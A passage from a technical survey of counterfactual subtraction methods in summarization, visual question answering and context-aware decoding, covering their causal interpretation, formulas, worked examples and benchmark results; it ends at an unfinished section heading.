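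Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, examined the role of wording directly. They wanted to detect omissions, which leave no words in the summary to check. Their method changes one fact in the source, say from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and scores the same summary under both versions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t}) - \log p(s_t \mid X_{CF}, s_{<t}) \right)$$

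$X_{CF}$ is the edited source and $T$ is the number of tokens in the summary $s$. The edit should lower the summary's probability more if the summary contains the fact than if it omits it. Because the formula uses logarithms and includes every token, $\Delta$ is the full effect of the edit on the log probability of this summary, divided by $T$.

The researchers built 80 pairs of summaries from meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair omitted a chosen fact. Averaged over several edits, the method reached an AUC between 0.764 and 0.825 with four language models. Using only the probability of the summary under the original source gave an AUC of about 0.6, so comparing two sources helped considerably, unlike in the test by Ma and colleagues. One likely reason is that each edit concerns a single fact that the researchers chose in advance.

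Karkehabadi and colleagues also ran controls that Xie and colleagues had not. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, while deleting an unrelated passage or using edits from other examples gave results near chance. The score therefore depends on the passage that contains the fact, but it also depends on how that passage is worded. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of rewrites that preserved the meaning, the AUC dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source affected the summary with the fact more than the one without it, as intended, but changing "simple" to "straightforward" affected the summary without the fact more.

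## Visual question answering with the image removed

The subtraction in CoCo comes from visual question answering, or VQA, in which a model receives an image and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. On the dataset VQA v1, a program that answers "tennis" to every question about sports is right about 40 percent of the time. One that answers "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" is right about 90 percent of the time, because people mostly ask about things in the picture. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how much the question alone contributes to an answer and to remove that contribution.

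VQA v2, the successor dataset, pairs each question with two images for which the correct answers differ. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model trained only on the questions still gets about 44 percent right. A third dataset, VQA-CP v2 (for "changing priors"), splits the VQA v2 questions so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A model that relies on answer frequencies from training does badly on it.

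### The graph and its three effects

The causal graph has four variables: the question $Q$, the image $V$, the answer $A$, and $K$, the joint knowledge that the model extracts by combining question and image. There are five arrows:

$$Q \to A, \qquad V \to A, \qquad Q \to K, \qquad V \to K, \qquad K \to A$$

The arrow from $Q$ to $A$ represents what the trained weights make of the question without the image, which Niu and colleagues call language bias. Let $Z_{q,v,k}$ be the score of one candidate answer, with an asterisk again marking a missing input. They define

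$$TE = Z_{q,v,k} - Z_{q^*,v^*,k^*}$$

$$NDE = Z_{q,v^*,k^*} - Z_{q^*,v^*,k^*}$$

$$TIE = TE - NDE = Z_{q,v,k} - Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$$

The system chooses the answer with the largest total indirect effect (TIE), not the one with the largest score.

These names don't quite match Pearl's. The total effect here comes from changing the question and the image together, but the natural direct effect comes from changing only the question. The difference between them, the TIE, therefore includes the image's direct effect on the answer as well as everything that passes through $K$. In this system $K$ takes its reference value whenever either input is missing, so $Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$ is the score without the image. The TIE is then the total effect of the image while the question stays fixed, and like CoCo's $E_X$ it includes the whole interaction between the image and the question.

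### How the network computes the scores

Three branches of the network each score every candidate answer. One processes only the question and gives $z_q$, one processes only the image and gives $z_v$, and one processes both and gives $z_k$. Training fits the question branch and the image branch to the correct answers separately, as well as fitting the combined score, so the question branch learns which answers usually go with which questions. The version with the best results, called SUM, combines the branches as

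$$Z_{q,v,k} = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A second version, called Harmonic, multiplies the three values $\sigma(z_q)$, $\sigma(z_v)$ and $\sigma(z_k)$ to get a product $p$ and uses $\log \frac{p}{1+p}$.

The network cannot process an input that isn't there. Niu and colleagues therefore replace the output of any branch that lacks an input with a number $c$, which is the same for every answer and amounts to a uniform guess. Training adjusts $c$ so that the answer probabilities without the image come close to those with it. For SUM the quantity that decides the answer is

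$$TIE = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k) - \log \sigma(z_q + 2c)$$

Their main example is the question "What color are the bananas?" about a picture of green bananas. Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the question branch gives "yellow" a high score. Some invented scores, with $c = 0$, show what the subtraction does:

| Answer | $z_q$ | $z_v + z_k$ | Score with image | Score without image | TIE |
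|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 4 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| green | 1 | 2 | −0.05 | −0.31 | 0.26 |
| fruit | −4 | 2 | −2.13 | −4.02 | 1.89 |

"Yellow" narrowly has the highest ordinary score. The image adds nothing to that score, so the subtraction reduces it to zero and puts "green" ahead of "yellow". But "fruit", which doesn't answer the question, now comes first.

This follows from the formula. If the image supports two answers equally, and by more than $2c$, the answer with the lower question score always has the higher TIE. Only the joint branch can prevent nonsensical answers, because it also processes the question. If it lowered the support for "fruit" from 2 to −1, that answer's TIE would be −0.99 and the model would answer "green".

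### Keeping the question, and the comparison with RUBi

Niu and colleagues distinguish a bad part of the language prior, such as the link between bananas and yellow, from a good part, such as the knowledge that the answer to a "what color" question is a color. They keep the question in both terms of the subtraction to preserve the good part, and they criticize RUBi for losing that part.

RUBi also has a question-only branch, but uses it only in training. The branch produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, which multiplies the main model's scores. In an example by Cadene and colleagues, the mask lowers the training loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it for a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns less from typical cases and more from exceptions. At test time, the main model's score $z_k$ alone determines the answer.

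Niu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing by the natural indirect effect (NIE). RUBi's combined score in training is $z_k\,\sigma(z_q)$. For the NIE, the question's direct input stays at its reference value $c$ while the joint knowledge changes:

$$NIE = z_k\,\sigma(c) - c\,\sigma(c) = (z_k - c)\,\sigma(c)$$

Since $c$ is the same for every answer, this ranks the answers exactly as $z_k$ does. The TIE keeps the actual question:

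$$TIE = z_k\,\sigma(z_q) - c\,\sigma(z_q) = (z_k - c)\,\sigma(z_q)$$

Here a higher question score helps any answer for which $z_k$ exceeds $c$, so this version uses the question as context, whereas with SUM it hurts an answer that the image supports. Both versions are total indirect effects on the same kind of graph. The causal definition specifies which inputs to change, but the formula that combines the branches determines whether the prior counts for or against an answer.

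### Results and the assumed output for a missing image

Most of the experiments build on S-MRL, a simplified version of an earlier VQA network. The first four columns show percent accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 38.46 | 63.10 |
| RUBi | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 47.11 | 61.16 |
| RUBi, choosing by TIE | 89.90 | 32.39 | 42.01 | 54.69 | 60.53 |
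| SUM, joint branch only at test | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 | 48.27 | not reported |
| SUM, choosing by TIE | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 55.05 | 60.94 |

Counterfactual VQA raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by almost 17 points and lowered it on VQA v2 by about two. Roughly ten of the 17 points came from training with the extra branches, and the subtraction added the other seven. Accuracy more than doubled on yes/no questions but rose by only 2.4 points on questions in the "other" category, such as those about colors or kinds of objects.

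Accuracy depends heavily on $c$. With one value for all answers, it was 55.05 percent. When Niu and colleagues made the values follow the answer frequencies in the training data, it was 38.06 percent, slightly worse than S-MRL with no correction. When the network learned a separate value for each answer without constraint, it fell to 27.52 percent. The Harmonic version was somewhat less sensitive, with accuracies of 51.27, 46.29 and 31.27 percent in the same three settings.

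The argument for the uniform value is that a person with no information would guess at random. But the network never produced an output without an image, so no fact about the network could make one of the three values correct. The evidence for the uniform value is that it gives the best accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, which is a reason to use it in a product but not to believe that it measures the effect of the question.

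The effect of the subtraction also depends on $c$. If $c$ is very large, $\log \sigma(z_q + 2c)$ is close to zero for every answer, and the subtraction changes almost nothing. If $c$ is very negative, the term approaches $z_q + 2c$, and the subtraction removes the question's entire score. The differences between answers remain even as the term goes to minus infinity, and those differences determine which answer wins. This contradicts Niu and colleagues, who write that a very negative $c$ also leaves the bias in place because the term goes to minus infinity for every answer.

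### What VQA-CP rewards

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argued that high accuracy on VQA-CP is weak evidence that a model uses the image. For a given type of question, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so if "yes" was common in training, "no" is common in the test. A method can therefore gain accuracy simply by avoiding the answers that were common in training.

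They demonstrated this with a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, with probability inversely proportional to their frequency in training. It got 83.25 percent of yes/no questions and 49.30 percent of number questions right, better than any published method they compared it with, but only 0.02 percent of the other questions. When they had an ordinary trained model discard its top answer every time, its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98 to 82.44 percent.

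Teney and colleagues criticized two further habits. Researchers often tuned their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no separate validation set. They also retrained their methods on VQA v2 to show that the methods did no harm on ordinary data, but the answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so there is less of a prior to invert. Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, and judging methods mainly on "other" questions.

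Niu and colleagues ran the held-out test, and the results for their best version, SUM with S-MRL, support the objection. It answered 66.24 percent of the held-out yes/no questions correctly, compared with 90.61 percent on the test set. Better use of the image should improve both scores, so a model that does 24 points better where the frequencies are reversed is probably benefiting from the reversal. This problem doesn't show up when the model is retrained on VQA v2, where its accuracy on yes/no questions was 81.13 percent.

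The Harmonic version does better. Built on another network, UpDn, it scored 79.09 percent on the held-out yes/no questions and 74.81 on the test set, where plain UpDn had scored 42.27. Teney and colleagues' UpDn baseline reached 79.45 on the held-out questions, so the Harmonic version seems to have gained a lot on the test set while losing almost no accuracy on familiar data. In the Harmonic formula, the question score can lower an answer's TIE by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so it cannot invert the prior as strongly as SUM.

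### A different graph

Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, objected that Counterfactual VQA corrects for shortcuts from the question but not from the image. They report that the method sometimes names a prominent object when the question calls for a number or for yes or no, the same kind of error as answering "fruit" in the invented example.

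Their method, Possible Worlds VQA, separates the correct answer from the model's estimate $\hat{A}$. In their graph the correct answer is a cause of both the question and the image, and the annotator's experience is an unobserved confounder that influences the choice of question and answer. Their subtraction keeps the question and the image, and removes only the joint knowledge:

$$TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(z_q, z_v, z_{k^*})$$

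Here $h$ is the formula that combines the branches. This is closer to Pearl's definition, with the question and image as one joint cause and $K$ as the mediator. But when Vosoughi and colleagues describe how the system chooses answers, they give the earlier formula, which also removes the image, so it is unclear which formula produced their results.

With S-MRL, the method reached 60.26 percent on VQA-CP v2. Nearly all of the improvement over Counterfactual VQA was on number questions, where accuracy rose from 21.50 to 59.13 percent. On VQA v2, accuracy on number questions was 43.17 percent, against 43.86 for Counterfactual VQA. Better counting should have raised accuracy on VQA v2 too, so the gain on VQA-CP v2 may also come from the reversed frequencies.

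The confounder also matters less than the graph suggests. An annotator's habits can explain why the weights came to link certain questions with certain answers. But once a researcher chooses the inputs, those habits are no longer a confounder, and the same is true of the news events behind an article and its summary.

### Removing the image from current models

Vision-language models, which have largely replaced these systems, combine an image encoder with a large language model and write their answers as text. Most of them also run on text alone, so researchers can observe how they respond without an image, which Counterfactual VQA had to assume. Visual contrastive decoding and Self-Critical Inference compare runs on original and altered inputs to correct the text as the model writes it. To measure how much a model relies on the images, researchers usually compare its accuracy with and without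 them.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy, and they often described images they had not been given. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent.

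Such ratios overstate the role of prior knowledge because they count lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the accuracy $g$ expected from chance:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - g}{a_{\text{image}} - g}$$

For a small Qwen model, the uncorrected ratio was 0.83 on the benchmark BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The correction lowered these ratios to 0.27 and 0.66, so the model depended on the image far more in BLINK than in MathVerse.

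In some newer tests, models can answer few questions from prior knowledge alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra without the images or videos passed only 4 of 522 visual reasoning tasks on all three attempts, and 67 on at least one. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller open models on questions from 21 benchmarks. Their accuracy was 40 to 69 percent with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it. The share of accuracy that remains without the image evidently depends on the questions as much as on the models.

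Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the image fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Because the filter removes questions on which the prior happens to be right, it leaves those on which the prior is misleading, so accuracy on the remaining set probably understates how well the models can use the image.

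*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examines individual questions in MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image. On 20.2 percent of the questions, three models together scored exactly the same with and without the image. On more than half of those questions, all three models were wrong both times. When the researchers randomly reassigned the results without images to other questions, 17.0 percent still matched, so the observed share was only about three percentage points higher than random matching would produce.

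### What counts as no image

The choice of reference input still matters, even though the model now computes the output itself. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. In tests by Degtiarev and colleagues, GPT-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5 percent of questions without the image and 10.3 percent with it. A model that declines to answer will seem to depend more on the image than one that guesses, even if both have the same prior knowledge.

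Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, found that vision-language models given no image are much less accurate, have unreliable confidence, and behave differently from the language models they were built on. A text-only run therefore reflects both the model's prior knowledge and how it handles an unfamiliar kind of input.

Accuracy without the image also doesn't show whether the model used the image when it had one. The prior and the image may each be enough for the right answer, as with predictable words in CoCo. Images that contradict the prior separate their effects. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) pairs each of 300 questions with one image that fits the prior and two that don't. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and were right 2.12 percent of the time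 on average.

Such images are hard to make, partly because image generators seem to have similar priors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) accepted only 54.5 percent of 936 generated candidates, and 36.4 percent of those for counting. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing plots with a program. Each question comes with two plots that differ in one fact, so that the correct answer is different for each, and the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer scores zero. Without images, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions but scored zero on these pairs.

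Ye and colleagues also found that training can improve a model's score on a visual benchmark even when the images are removed from the training problems. They trained a small model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, and replaced every training image with a gray rectangle. When tested with real images, the model showed 52 percent of the improvement that training with real images gave. For a larger model, the figure was 78 percent.

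### The strength of the prior

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, measured the prior for individual examples. In one, the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" accompanies a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. Let $\hat{w}$ be the word the model chooses from the caption alone, such as "volleyball", and $w$ the correct word. The strength of the prior is

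$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{caption})}{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{caption}) + P(w \mid \text{caption})}$$

With the image present, all five models tested made more errors when the prior was stronger. This held even when the models had correctly answered separate questions about who was playing what. In those cases, accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when $p_{\text{ling}}$ was at least 0.99.

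That comparison is observational, and captions with strong priors may be harder for other reasons. Fang and colleagues therefore also reworded captions to weaken the prior while keeping the same visual facts, for example replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". This sometimes changed the answer, but they selected the pairs to show that it can, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often it does.

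Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, use "prior" differently, to mean an outdated statement in the prompt about where an item is on a computer screen. They added such a statement while keeping the screenshot and question fixed. This changed between 4.1 and 33.5 percent of the answers that four models had previously got right, while adding irrelevant text changed 1.5 to 3.7 percent. The intervention is clean, but it measures a conflict between two parts of the input rather than between the input and knowledge stored in the weights.

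Fang and colleagues suggest that simple conflicts like the one on the beach may soon stop revealing language bias, because larger models often override a misleading caption. They recommend harder tests, in which the visual evidence is incomplete, ambiguous or spread across the image.

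## Subtracting the no-context prediction while generating text

CoFactSum, which subtracts a prediction made from a masked document while it writes a summary, needs a second decoder, a classifier and two tuned weights. A simpler method, context-aware decoding, uses one language model without further training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) run the model with and without the context at every token and favor the tokens that the context makes more likely. In their opening example, the prompt for the language model LLaMA includes a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won.

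### The formula and two examples

Let $c$ be the context, $x$ the question, $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far and $\ell$ the model's logits. The next token comes from the distribution

$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\ell(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where softmax is the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ gives the context more weight. A logit differs from a log probability only by a number that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such a number. The new distribution is therefore proportional to

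$$p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The logarithm of the fraction is the pointwise mutual information between the context and the token, defined as $\log \frac{p(c, y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$, which equals $\log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}$. It is positive if the context makes the token more likely and zero if the context makes no difference. Strictly, $p(y)$ is an average over all the contexts that might have come with the question, and the model's prediction without a passage may not equal that average.

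The causal interpretation doesn't depend on that equality. Like CoCo's difference, the log ratio is a controlled direct effect of the context on each token, with the earlier tokens held fixed. Those earlier tokens were generated with the context and are also fed to the run without it, so the context indirectly influences that run from the second token on.

Here are some invented probabilities for the World Cup question. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight is the square of the probability with the text, divided by the probability without it.

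| Answer | With the text | Without the text | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The text had already raised the probability of "Three" from 0.1 to 0.4, but "Two" was still more likely. The subtraction amplifies this change enough to put "Three" ahead.

The same arithmetic can lower the probability of an answer that the context and the prior both support, because the formula penalizes an answer for being likely without the context. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.95 without it, perhaps because the passage mentions other names that could be answers. The weights are $0.90^2/0.95 = 0.85$ for this answer and $0.10^2/0.05 = 0.20$ for everything else, so its probability falls to 0.81. At $\alpha = 3$ it would fall below one half.

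This happens with real models too. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B what year the US hockey team won the Olympics and gave it a passage that names 1960 and 1980. The model answered "1960" under ordinary sampling and "not provided" under context-aware decoding. When asked who plays Zooey in a film, it named the actress, Rashida Jones, under ordinary sampling but the character under context-aware decoding.

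### Probabilities and their logarithms

CoCo averages differences between probabilities, whereas context-aware decoding uses differences between their logarithms. The two scales can rank the same changes in opposite orders:

| Probability without and with the context | Difference | Difference of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

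A rise in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 hardly affects how often the model writes it, so it would add almost nothing to a CoCo score. On the log scale, the same rise is the largest change in the table, because the probability grew tenfold. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different effects, so a claim that the context had "more influence" on one word than on another may hold on only one scale.

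Interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 with neither the context nor the relevant prior knowledge, 0.05 with either one and 0.25 with both. Each cause multiplies the probability by five whether or not the other is present, so the two do not interact on the log-probability scale. On the probability scale, the interaction is $0.25 - 0.05 - 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.16$, which is two thirds of the total change.

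During text generation, subtracting on the log scale can give a high weight to a token that the model would normally almost never write. If a token has a probability of one in ten million without the context and one in ten thousand with it, its weight at $\alpha = 1$ is $(10^{-4})^2/10^{-7} = 0.1$, not far below the 0.85 of the well-supported answer above. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in Mistral-7B, which produced rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate when the subtraction was strong.

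Many versions of the method therefore add a plausibility constraint, which allows only tokens whose probability with the full input is at least $\beta$ times that of the most likely token, for instance with $\beta = 0.1$. This constraint greatly affects the results, even though it is unrelated to the effect of the context.

### Results when the context is right by definition

Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries and $\alpha = 1$ for questions in which the context contradicts the prior. In one test, NQ-Swap, another name replaces the correct answer in the passage, and the model should give the replacement. LLaMA-30B's share of exact matches rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent on NQ-Swap and from 23.8 to 34.0 percent on the unaltered questions. For summaries of XSum articles, the model's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 47.7 to 66.4.

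The exception was FLAN-T5, whose training had included the unaltered questions. Its larger version fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent on those questions but gained about four points on NQ-Swap. One would expect this if the subtraction penalizes known answers.

*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) replicated the method with eight models. FactKB scores improved for six of them on CNN and Daily Mail articles and for all eight on XSum. On Debatepedia, where each summary has to answer a query about a debate, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 raised the average FactKB score from 32.7 to 38.7 but lowered a measure of word overlap with the reference summaries from 15.5 to 14.5. Running the model a second time, without the context, also increased the time per token from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds.

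Lee and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on six more recent models. It raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradict the memorized fact and lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it turned 7.1 percent of the previously correct answers into wrong ones.

They also pointed out that the run without the context usually changes the instruction as well as removing the passage. The full prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, which makes no sense without one, so researchers remove or reword that instruction. To separate the effects, Lee and colleagues replaced the passage with one from another example, or replaced the instruction with its opposite, telling the model to ignore the passage. They then measured how much the log probability of the words the model had written fell. Replacing the passage had a far larger effect, with a median ratio of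 22 to 1 across models, and alone accounted for 85 percent of the drop caused by the usual no-context prompt. Replacing both lowered the log probability by only 0.77 times the sum of the separate drops, so the two effects are not additive even on the log scale.

The instruction had most of its effect when the passage contradicted the model's prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues' own method therefore subtracts the predictions from the two changed prompts separately and gives the instruction twice the weight of the passage. It gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and used about three times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

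### Visual contrastive decoding as a total indirect effect

Visual contrastive decoding applies the same formula to images. The second run keeps the question and replaces the image $v$ with a very noisy copy $v^*$. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, connect it with Counterfactual VQA. With $Z$ for the logits and $q$ for the question and the words so far, the derivation takes three lines:

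$$p(y) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\,Z(v,q) - \alpha\,Z(v^*,q)\right]$$

$$= \exp\left[Z(v,q)\right] \cdot \exp\left[\alpha\left(Z(v,q) - Z(v^*,q)\right)\right]$$

$$= \exp\left[Z(v,q)\right] \cdot \exp\left[TIE/\tau\right], \qquad \tau = 1/\alpha$$

The first factor is the ordinary output, and the second reweights each token by the total indirect effect (TIE). Counterfactual VQA drops the first factor and picks the answer with the largest TIE, as visual contrastive decoding would if $\alpha$ were extremely large.

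The algebra is correct, but as in Counterfactual VQA, this TIE is just the effect of replacing the image while the question and earlier words stay fixed. Adding the same number to all the logits of one run changes no probability, so only the difference between two tokens' TIEs is meaningful. The causal definition also does not determine $\alpha$, which sets how much to exaggerate the effect after measuring it.

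Tang and colleagues' method, Self-Critical Inference, replaces the single noisy image with an average over several dummy images, such as a black rectangle and pictures with different amounts of noise. To make answers less sensitive to phrasing, it also runs several rewordings of the prompt and takes the highest logit each token receives. In the main settings, it gives the difference between the predictions from the real and dummy images a weight of 5, compared with 1 in a typical use of visual contrastive decoding.

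### Wrong answers that don't depend on the image

Tang and colleagues built DRBench to find errors that come from the prior. For each model, it selects the questions that get the same wrong answer whether the model is given the real image, a black image or a noisy one. Of 13,251 questions from six benchmarks, it selected 2,155 (16 percent) for LLaVA-NeXT and 1,407 (11 percent) for Qwen2-VL.

These counts do not show which of the two models relies more on prior knowledge. LLaVA-NeXT made more mistakes of every kind, with an overall accuracy of 70.5 percent compared with 80.6 percent for Qwen2-VL, and the selected questions make up about 55 percent of each model's errors. The counts also leave out correct answers that would stay the same without the image. Some of the matches must be coincidences, since a model that guesses among four options will sometimes repeat its earlier mistake.

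The table gives percent accuracy on the selected questions and on all six benchmarks. Self-Critical Inference uses seven runs per token for the selected questions and five for the full benchmarks.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, selected | Qwen2-VL, selected | LLaVA-NeXT, all | Qwen2-VL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.0 | 6.1 | 70.5 | 80.6 |
| Largest TIE | 14.7 | 16.4 | 70.4 | 80.7 |
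| Visual contrastive decoding | 14.7 | 17.1 | 70.7 | 80.9 |
| Self-Critical Inference | 27.0 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 81.0 |

LLaVA-NeXT starts at zero because only questions it got wrong were selected. Qwen2-VL starts slightly higher because it samples its answers, so it sometimes gets a selected question right. When a model's original answer is wrong, changing it can only help. On a question with four options, choosing one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time, which is better than any method in the table. The full benchmarks are a fairer test, and the gains on them are at most 0.4 points.

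Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method and their benchmark use the same dummy images, so they also tested each model on the questions selected for the other, this time including questions on which rewording the prompt changed the answer. Qwen2-VL gained 2.5 points and LLaVA-NeXT gained 3.7, compared with about 15 for each model on its own questions. The method seems to help a little beyond the selection effect.

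The plausibility constraint prevents much larger losses in accuracy. On a validation set, Self-Critical Inference lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 81.1 to 68.9 percent without the constraint, but only to 81.0 percent with it. For the full benchmarks, Tang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.8, so the correction could only choose among tokens that already had nearly equal probabilities.

### When the context is wrong

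All these methods assume that the answer should follow the input. That is reasonable for a summary, but a retrieved passage may be false. Jiang and colleagues show what the subtraction does in that case by writing it as one member of a family:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1-\tau}\, p_c(y)^{\tau}$$

Here $p_0$ is the prediction without the context and $p_c$ the one with it. At $\tau = 0$ the model ignores the context, at $\tau = 1$ it decodes normally, and context-aware decoding corresponds to $\tau = 1 + \alpha$. (This $\tau$ is not the one in the derivation for images.)

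One of their questions is about the capital of France, with a passage that gives the answer as Lyon. Suppose the model's odds are 9 to 1 for Paris without the passage and 9 to 1 for Lyon with it. The two cities are equally likely at $\tau = 0.5$. At $\tau = 2$, which is context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$, the odds are 729 to 1 for Lyon. No value of $\tau$ above 1 can restore the correct answer, because the subtraction only amplifies the change that the passage caused.

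To test both kinds of conflict, Jiang and colleagues asked each model the questions without a passage to find out which facts it knew. They then tested unknown facts with a correct passage, known facts with a false passage, and known facts with a correct passage, using 400 questions of each kind. The figures are exact-match percentages.

| Model and method | Unknown fact, correct passage | Known fact, false passage | Known fact, correct passage |
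|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama3-8B, context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama3-8B, adaptive | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, context-aware | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

Even ordinary decoding almost always followed the false passage. More surprisingly, context-aware decoding also did badly when the passage was correct. Many of its answers failed because they were too long or too short. Llama3-8B tended to continue after the right name and copy sentences from the passage, while Qwen2.5-7B often stopped early, writing "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming". One likely reason for the short answers is that the model can predict "Fleming" from "Alexander" without the passage, and the subtraction penalizes words that are predictable without it. Exact match counts both kinds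 of answer as wrong, which may partly explain why Shi and colleagues found gains on ordinary questions and Jiang and colleagues found large losses.

Jiang and colleagues' adaptive method sets $\tau$ at each token by comparing the highest probability in the run with the passage to the highest in the run without it. If the probability is higher with the passage, $\tau$ is $1 + s$, and otherwise it is $1 - s$, where $s$ grows from 0 to 1 with the distance between the two distributions. On questions about known facts with a false passage, the method raised exact matches to between 15.8 and 33.3 percent across four models. But confidence is a poor substitute for reliability, and the models still failed on at least two thirds of these questions. The method also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the ordinary Natural Questions from 60.4 to 48.4 percent.

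*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) addresses a milder problem, in which an unhelpful passage makes the model lose a correct answer. In one example, the question is when the United States normalized relations with China (January 1, 1979). The passage mentions a major announcement in 1978, and the model given this passage answers "1978" under both ordinary and context-aware decoding.

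Tao and Agrawal's method usually chooses either the prediction with the context or the one without it, instead of combining them. If the two are similar and the no-context prediction is confident, the method uses the no-context prediction unchanged. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the context, and subtracts the no-context prediction only if the one with the context is nearly tied between two tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, exact matches on NQ-Swap were 50.6 percent for ordinary decoding with the passage, 49.4 percent for context-aware decoding and 54.6 percent for the new method. The benefit on misleading passages is less certain, because they report 66.0 percent in their main results and 30.0 percent in a test of the thresholds, apparently for the same model and settings.

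The method used subtraction for only 1 to 2 percent of tokens, and removing that step made almost no difference on a sample of 100 questions of each type. So most of the benefit came from deciding which prediction to trust, rather than from subtracting one from the other. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) keeps the original aim of making the answer follow the context, but adjusts the subtraction to the severity of the predicted conflict.

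### Does better output show that the effect was measured correctly?

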